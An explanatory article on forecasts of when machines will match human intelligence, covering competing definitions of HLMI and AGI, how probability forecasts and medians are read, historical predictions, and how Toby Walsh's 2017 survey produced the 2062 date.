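# Forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence, and the 2062 prediction of 2018

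## What a forecast of human-level machine intelligence says

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are estimates of when computers will be able to do the work that people do. Researchers have published such estimates since the 1950s, at first as personal predictions and later through surveys of experts, projections of computing power and regular panels of forecasters. In November 2018 the press reported that Toby Walsh, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, expected machines to match people by 2062. That year was the median answer in a survey Walsh had run in early 2017, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are put in date order.

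The year in a headline can be a median answer, one researcher's own belief or a date by which something will happen. To interpret the year, a reader needs to know what the machines would have to be able to do and how likely the forecaster thought it was that they could do it by then.

### What the machines would have to do

Most of the surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which comes from a questionnaire that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they wanted a new term because "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance and the existing labels would have tied them to one camp or another. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human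 was. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not specifying whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, kept their wording, so the 2062 date refers to this definition of HLMI.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, uses the same term for something harder. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines HLMI as arriving once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. This definition replaces "most" with "every" and "as well as" with "better", and adds a condition about cost. In their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also told respondents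 to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Hospitals could therefore still employ human nurses decades after HLMI arrived.

Some respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why they were so far apart, though part of the gap may be a framing effect, a change in the answers caused only by how a question is asked.

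Companies and newspapers prefer to speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Beyond that the definitions part ways:

- OpenAI's charter speaks of "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reserves the term for AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on projects that last months.
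- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most exact wording. A commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave the economy out. Their AGI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score it from 0 to 100% on ten mental abilities of equal weight, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people.

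Several of these definitions deliberately leave out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Others regard the omission as a fault. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It argues that a definition that seems to exclude walking is not very general.

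Nobody can settle whether AGI has already arrived because so many definitions are in use. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model GPT-6 Astra had opened "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Walsh doubted the claim and said that there will probably never be a single test. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes some of the disagreement to people confusing the breadth of a machine's abilities with their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were broad but barely articulate, so anyone who cares only about breadth can say that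 AGI arrived several years ago.

Superintelligence is a higher level of ability than HLMI. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". For their questionnaire, he and Müller used a more practical definition, machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, and asked how likely it was to follow within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The two are therefore separate events with separate dates, although people who say "AGI" now often mean something close to superintelligence.

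A system might prove theorems but be unable to nurse a patient. The theorem proving is plausible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model produced the proof and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. Yet theorem proving alone, however good, satisfies none of the definitions above, though they disagree over how much the nursing matters. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, mathematics is worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5, a 2025 model, already had all ten, but it had none of the ten for storing new long-term memories.

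| Term and source | What machines must do | Does failure at nursing rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | Most professions, as well as a typical human | No, if they manage most other professions |
| HLMI: Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes |
| Full automation of labour: Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes |
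| AGI: Forecasting Research Institute | Nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than most professionals | No, if nursing counts as physical work |
| AGI: Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities, at the level of a well-educated adult | No, if only the physical skills are missing |
| Superintelligence: Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, far better than any human | No, if they excel in most other professions |

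The first row is stricter than it looks, because whatever keeps a machine from nursing, presumably poor dexterity, would also keep it from cooking, cleaning and laying bricks. A machine limited to desk jobs might qualify if "most" means most of the professions on a list, but it might not if "most" is measured by the number of workers in them.

Two people who agreed about every technical development of the next fifty years could therefore still give dates decades apart. Grace and colleagues noted that surveys with less demanding definitions of HLMI should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. It is unclear whether respondents read the definitions that closely, since Walsh's experts, with the looser wording, and the AI Impacts respondents of 2016, with the stricter one, gave dates within a decade of each other. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but many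 respondents may have been answering a vaguer question about "human-level AI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, itself confuses the definitions by attaching Müller and Bostrom's to a result from AI Impacts.

### A probability spread over years

Few forecasters believe that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive in one particular year, so a full forecast is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think that HLMI might never arrive.

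Surveyors usually ask for three points on a forecaster's probability distribution. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, a spread of more than half a century. The year 2022 passed without HLMI, but this counts for very little against the forecast, because someone who gives a 10% chance of HLMI by a certain date also gives a 90% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

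Forecasts also come with conditions. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts used the same wording in its HLMI question. If a world war stopped research in 2030, the dates would be untested rather than wrong. More recent forecasters worry about a deliberate slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody slows the work down by much.

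The headline year of a forecast can depend on the assumption that AGI will arrive. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. For a forecaster who holds exactly these views, the probability without that assumption is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). It reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than the headline date.

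### What a median leaves out

Suppose that five respondents give 50% dates of 2030, 2040, 2062, 2100 and never. The median is 2062, with two answers before it and two after, since "never" can be ranked after every year. The five answers have no mean, because "never" can't be added to the four years. A surveyor who wants a mean has to drop that answer, which gives 2058 but excludes the most sceptical respondent. Means are also sensitive to extreme answers. If the 2100 answer were 2900 instead, the mean of the four years would rise to 2258, while the median of all five answers would still be 2062.

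Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Seven answered "never", and the averages exclude them. The rest could choose any year up to 5000, and some chose very distant ones, so the mean was 2081 while the median was 2040. That mean is later than the median date for a 90% chance.

Two of the five imaginary respondents expect HLMI more than twenty years before 2062, and one does not expect it at all. Even the person who answered 2062 may not be confident in that date, since it is only the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving. The same person might give 2030 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Nobody in Walsh's survey could have chosen 2062, because the options went from 2050 to 2075. He calculated the median by interpolating between them.

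To get AI Impacts' headline years, Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can differ from the median of the individual 50% dates, so a comparison between surveys can mix two different measures of the typical forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, observes that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement, so the same answers can yield more than one date.

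### How to score a forecaster

If HLMI arrived in 2035, that alone would not refute a forecaster whose 50% date was 2062. If her 10% date was 2033, she had given arrival by 2035 a little more than one chance in ten, and events with that probability are common. Arrival in 2090 would not refute her either, because she had given a 50% chance that HLMI would not have arrived by 2062. Arrival in 2035 would favour a rival who had said 60% by that year, but HLMI can arrive for the first time only once, so there would be a single comparison, and it would come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe.

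This problem can be avoided by scoring forecasters on milestones, which are narrower achievements that an outsider can check. Grace and colleagues included 32 of them in their 2016 survey, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. Respondents expected 20 to be feasible within ten years, and the researchers thought this would later provide evidence of how reliable individual experts are.

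The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster has to average less than that over many questions to show any skill.

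Experts have forecast whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If AI solves one in time, o is 1, so an expert who said 81% scores (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 and one who said 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If AI doesn't, o is 0 and their scores are 0.656 and 0.09.

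Scoring only the questions decided before their deadline favors forecasters who gave high probabilities. A question with a deadline of 2040 can resolve "yes" in any year before then but cannot resolve "no" until 2040, so every question decided early is a "yes". Short deadlines avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for instance, checks forecasts about a single year after that year is over.

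Even a long run of good scores is indirect evidence, because no expert has a track record on AGI itself. A person who correctly predicts next year's mathematics results may still be wrong about how long machines will then take to be able to do every human job.

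## Predictions by individual researchers and the first expert survey, 1957 to 2013

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk that Simon gave in 1957. A computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk, which show how little evidence Simon had. One program could find proofs of theorems, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could handle the basics of chess.

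The ten years ran out in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. Unless an earlier computer proof counts, the theorem came 59 years late, with the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The other two predictions are harder to judge because they depend on the opinions of critics and psychologists. In an email exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Presumably he meant that he had correctly predicted what computers would do, since the ten-year deadline was plainly wrong.

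None of the four achievements amounts to human-level machine intelligence. Simon came closer to predicting it when he said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

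That doubt may go too far. Comparative advantage concerns relative cost, so people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a surgeon who mops floors faster than the hospital's cleaner should still spend her day operating. On this reading, Simon expected people to still be working in 1980, but his technical claim was about as strong as it sounds.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range from about 1972 to 1989, if anyone built one within a century. He thought such a machine could design a better one, after which nobody would need to work. In 1962 he put the date at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual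 activity, would more likely than not be built before 2000. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

All those dates have passed. Good was predicting something closer to superintelligence than to HLMI, so his forecasts required more progress than Simon's. The central dates he gave in 1959, 1962 and 1970 were 20, 16 and 24 years away, so by his own estimates the machine was no closer after eleven years of research.

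### Minsky's disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, owes much of his reputation for optimism to words he denied saying. Darrach (1970) described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*. According to Muehlhauser, the article quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest.

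Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that the article described robot demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though he may have said it.

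Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range in print before 1981, and Minsky's published statements from the 1960s were optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Neither had happened when he died in 2016.

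Researchers were in a sober mood when the late-1970s deadlines arrived. The AI historian Daniel Crevier judged that intelligent machines seemed no closer at the end of that decade than at its start. By the early 1980s, researchers could offer expert systems, programs that each apply the rules of one narrow speciality. The first commercially successful one configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

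### The sceptics and the survey of 1972

Simon, Good and Minsky may not have been typical of their colleagues, since the great majority of early AI publications don't predict when machines will match human intelligence. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could learn to read print faster than a human. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

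In the first known survey of experts, in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. The median answer, between 1992 and 2022, was later than the dates Simon and Good had given but still too early.

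Müller and Bostrom give different figures for the same poll, with only 18% of respondents expecting success within 20 years. But their percentages add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people. If so, converting them to percentages brings them within about two points of Muehlhauser's figures.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Few researchers gave dates after the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser mentions a later literature search that found only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and calculated when computers would match it if the trend in computing power continued.

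The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same approach to arrive at 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. It is the best known of these individual dates still in the future. He explained on the radio programme Science Friday that he had estimated human ability at about a trillion calculations per second and expected computers to reach that speed in 2029.

Kurzweil has not changed his prediction. In June 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus thought Kurzweil had moved his date to 2032, and received an email correcting him. Marcus (2024) quotes the email in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and still expected it by 2029. The later date was for matching the best human poets, which he considered a higher bar. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises a podcast conversation in which he repeated the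 2029 date and said that people "really won't be convinced in 2026", though perhaps in 2027 or 2028. The reception of OpenAI's announcement of "the AGI era" in September 2026 supports what he said about that year. As of December 2026 his prediction has three years left, and because he attaches no probability to it, nobody can say how surprised he should be if it fails.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

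Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had collected the statements for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The predictions took many forms, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave it a 50% probability, and the median for a group of experts. Some people had predicted only when a partial AI or a superintelligent one would arrive. He left those dates unadjusted, reasoning that there were about as many of one kind as of the other. The 95 years therefore do not all refer to the same event. Armstrong also had to judge what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years".

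Armstrong and Sotala did not expect the experts to predict well. Research on expertise suggests that people become good at judgements when they make them often and quickly learn whether they were right, but a person who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. They also distinguished steady work, which managers can schedule tolerably well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for so long that they thought a solution was probably not close. A proof found with AI settled it fourteen years later, in November 2026. Forecasts that faster computers will lead to human-level AI assume that only steady work remains, and Armstrong and Sotala noted that many forecasters never argued for this assumption.

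The collected dates disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between predictions common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations of how people choose their dates:

- **People predict AI for the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by it.** Among 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. The data did not support the idea.
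- **AI is always 15 to 25 years away.** Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 lay 16 to 25 years ahead, or 34%. So did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert, or 39%. They called the first figure weak evidence of a preference for that range.

They found the similarity between the two groups more striking than the clustering. After seeing much the same pattern in fifteen predictions that had already failed, they concluded that experts added nothing to predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

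### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each prediction was reached, and one of the labels was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread the column.

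As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was labelled an expert. Grace thought that only about ten entries were obviously misplaced, but the comparison is still weak evidence on whether expertise helps.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the predictor's field, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the collection for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65.

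| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years (Armstrong's recount) | Predicted AI in more than 75 years (Armstrong's recount) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Background seems to matter, but the numbers are small. The last column is based on 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the six others. But only about a quarter of the other AI researchers' predictions fall in that range. The saying that AI is always twenty years away fits AGI researchers and futurists much better.

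AI Impacts found almost no correlation (0.13) between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead, but this is a weak test of whether that distance has changed over time, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six predictions made before 1980 all looked ahead less than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The earliest forecasters who went on record were unusually optimistic, although AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the larger survey from that period does not show the same optimism.

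Selection bias is a bigger problem for such a collection. MIRI concedes that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to say so in public. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later.

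At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". People with such views seldom publish a date, so a collection of published dates will mostly leave them out.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey and received 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. A survey can include people who would not otherwise have volunteered a prediction, but it misses those who do not reply. The table gives the median year by which respondents gave each probability of HLMI, and their median probability that superintelligence would follow within thirty years.

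| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates to a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Delegates to two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
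| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

An obvious objection to the survey is that AGI delegates supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. They had come to Oxford because they believed AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. When Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI delegates but none of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software.

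The table shows roughly how much the AGI delegates affected the results. The other three groups had median 50% dates of 2048, 2050 and 2050, and the median of a combined group must lie between the medians of its parts. Without the AGI delegates, the headline year would therefore have been between 2048 and 2050, not 2040. Müller and Bostrom partly allowed for this by summarising the result as "2040-2050". The 10% date would hardly have changed, but the 75% figure for superintelligence would have fallen to between 50% and 60%.

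The sample also included skeptics, since many delegates to the philosophy conference were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of the field, had been a keynote speaker there but refused to take part in the survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If others refused for the same reason, the survey would have lost some of the latest predicted dates.

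Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, using personal emails, and got three more answers. Two of the three expected HLMI earlier than the median for their group, and the third expected it later. These answers showed no sign of bias, but the views of the other 25 remained unknown because they still had not replied.

Smaller polls had given similar dates. Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 conference for the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not, and the median answer was 2050. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 respondents gave median dates of 2045 for AI to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize and 2030 for it to pass the school exams that nine-year-olds take. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics in 2025 suggest that the 2030 forecast was too cautious, even though it came from enthusiasts.

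Müller and Bostrom wanted to measure opinion, and advised readers to take the results "with some grains of salt". Bostrom thought the experts had assigned too little probability to late dates. He used the survey in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought it a much larger audience. Others soon ran their own polls, including Walsh, whose 2017 survey was partly a response to this one.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

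Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honored for a long record of important work. Quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the AAAI asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, a rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

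Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline to the effect that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

The answer options cannot support that conclusion. Two-thirds of the Fellows chose "more than 25 years", which covers predictions of superintelligence in both 2042 and the year 3000. Fellows also could not give probabilities, so one who saw a 30% chance by 2035 would have had to give the same answer as one who saw no chance.

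Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had interpreted that answer as seeing no threat, but Russell did see one. He and Dafoe pointed out that the poll had no question about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded saw at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or catastrophic. Only 29 people in that group responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15.

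Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two sets of dates agree. Dafoe was not a neutral judge, because he was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, but readers can check the arithmetic. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 as their 50% date for HLMI, and only an even chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Someone with those views who was asked in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive would naturally choose "more than 25 years".

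In a friendly reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his poll had added useful data. The "never" answers give him some support. A quarter of his respondents chose "never", whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's did when asked for a 50% date. Some of that gap must come from the difference between the questions, since a person can expect machines to equal us but never greatly surpass us. It is impossible to tell how much comes from the choice of respondents, because nobody asked both groups the same question.

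## The 2062 date: a survey of 2017 and how it was reported

Toby Walsh's survey of early 2017 was mainly about jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that automation threatened 47% of employment in the United States over the next two decades. At a workshop, a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as at risk or not, and a program learned from those labels to classify 702 occupations. If the workshop had mislabelled many of the 70, the 47% would be wrong too, so Walsh asked many more people to classify the same 70. He added a last question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the year 2062 comes from the answers to that question.

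Walsh also wanted to update Müller and Bostrom's survey. He suspected that the AGI enthusiasts in their sample had strongly influenced their date of 2040, and that other AI researchers, many of whom work on narrow problems such as reading mammograms, would be more cautious. But machine learning had advanced so quickly since 2012 that people might now give earlier dates.

### The respondents and the questions

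The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. Of its 849 respondents, 200 had published at one of two selective AI conferences, held in 2011 and 2015. Another 101 were robotics experts who either had published at a leading robotics conference in 2016 or were Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The remaining 548 were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public.

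Walsh kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. He does not report how many people he approached in either expert group. Without a response rate, it is hard to judge whether researchers with strong views about automation were more likely to answer.

The readers volunteered for the survey after reading an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten some of the world's top poker players. The article also discussed Frey and Osborne's findings and ended with an invitation to take the survey. Reading it very likely affected their answers. The website's readers are also better educated than most people (85% have a degree) and fairly young, so they don't represent the public well, although Walsh uses them for that purpose.

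The survey had eight questions. The first seven each listed ten occupations, with links to descriptions of the work, and asked which of them machines were likely to take over within two decades. Walsh put the easy cases first so that people would not give up. The first list had the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's program rated most at risk and the five it rated least at risk. Each later list had occupations closer to the middle of the ratings, where the answer was less certain.

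Respondents reached the eighth question after judging 70 occupations, the hardest ones last. It asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom had defined it. Judging occupations first may have made their dates later, since respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Walsh did not ask anyone the HLMI question first, so the size of any such effect in his survey is unknown.

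The AI authors rated an average of 31.1 of the 70 occupations as at risk, compared with 29.0 for the roboticists and 36.5 for the readers. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two expert groups, but not the difference between either group and the readers. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the widest disagreements. For example, 39% of the readers thought economists were at risk, compared with 12% of the experts. For civil engineers, the figures were 30% and 6%. AI Impacts also noticed that the occupation results cover only 473 readers and found no explanation for why the other 75 are missing.

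### The answers on HLMI

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (200) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts (101) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation (548) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts in the two fields gave similar dates. The readers expected HLMI much sooner. Their median date for a 90% chance of HLMI is a year before the AI experts' median date for a 50% chance. The readers' 50% date is almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's, while the experts' 50% dates are more than twenty years later. This fits Walsh's suspicion about the AGI enthusiasts. Recent progress may have affected the experts' forecasts, but it did not bring their dates forward to 2040.

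Walsh found that people who expected HLMI later also tended to put fewer occupations at risk, and he took this as a sign that the answers were consistent. The readers' answers fit together well. Their median was 37 of the 70 occupations at risk by 2037, just over half, and they gave HLMI, which requires "most" professions, an even chance by 2039. The experts' answers are harder to reconcile. The AI authors' median was 33 occupations by 2037, three short of a majority, yet they gave HLMI an even chance only by 2061. Perhaps they expected the remaining occupations to take much longer. They may also have had a more demanding standard in mind than the definition they were given. In any case, the 70 are not a fair sample of all work, because Frey and Osborne chose occupations they could classify with confidence.

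Walsh presented these results as reassuring because the experts expected HLMI decades later than the readers did, which might give society more time to adapt than people feared. He recommended dampening public expectations, because AI research had lost funding before when progress fell short of hopes. He listed common sense, handling objects and understanding natural language among the fundamental obstacles still ahead. Language has since turned out to be much less of an obstacle than he suggested.

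### How the medians were calculated

For each probability, respondents had to choose 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never". None of the nine medians in the table is one of those options, so Walsh must have calculated them all. He says only that he interpolated the cumulative distribution function between the two nearest dates. That function gives the share of respondents who chose each listed year or an earlier one. Interpolating means drawing a straight line between two of those points and finding the year where it crosses 50%.

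For a median that falls between 2050 and 2075, the calculation is

median = 2050 + 25 × (50 − a) / (b − a)

where a is the percentage of respondents who chose 2050 or earlier and b is the percentage who chose 2075 or earlier. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a is 40 and b is 60. The line crosses 50% exactly halfway between the two dates, at 2062.5. If a is 45 and b is still 60, the crossing comes a third of the way along, at about 2058.

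In this invented case, if five people in every hundred chose 2050 instead of 2075, the median would move four years earlier, which is as large as the difference between the AI authors' 2061 and the roboticists' 2065. Walsh gives no margin of error for the HLMI dates. If the real answers were spread out as in the first example, chance differences in who replied would make a median from all 301 experts uncertain by about seven years in either direction.

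The straight line also treats everyone who chose 2075 as meaning some year between 2050 and 2075. But a respondent whose date was 2060 may well have picked 2050, the nearest option. If everyone chose the nearest option, "2050" would cover years up to about 2062 and "2075" would cover roughly the next 25 years. The same answers would then put the AI authors' median in the early 2070s.

The experts' 90% dates have a worse problem. Both medians fall after 2100, and the next option, "after 2100", has no year, so the line has no endpoint. Walsh does not say whether he assigned a year to that option or extended the line from the earlier answers past 2100, though he may have done either.

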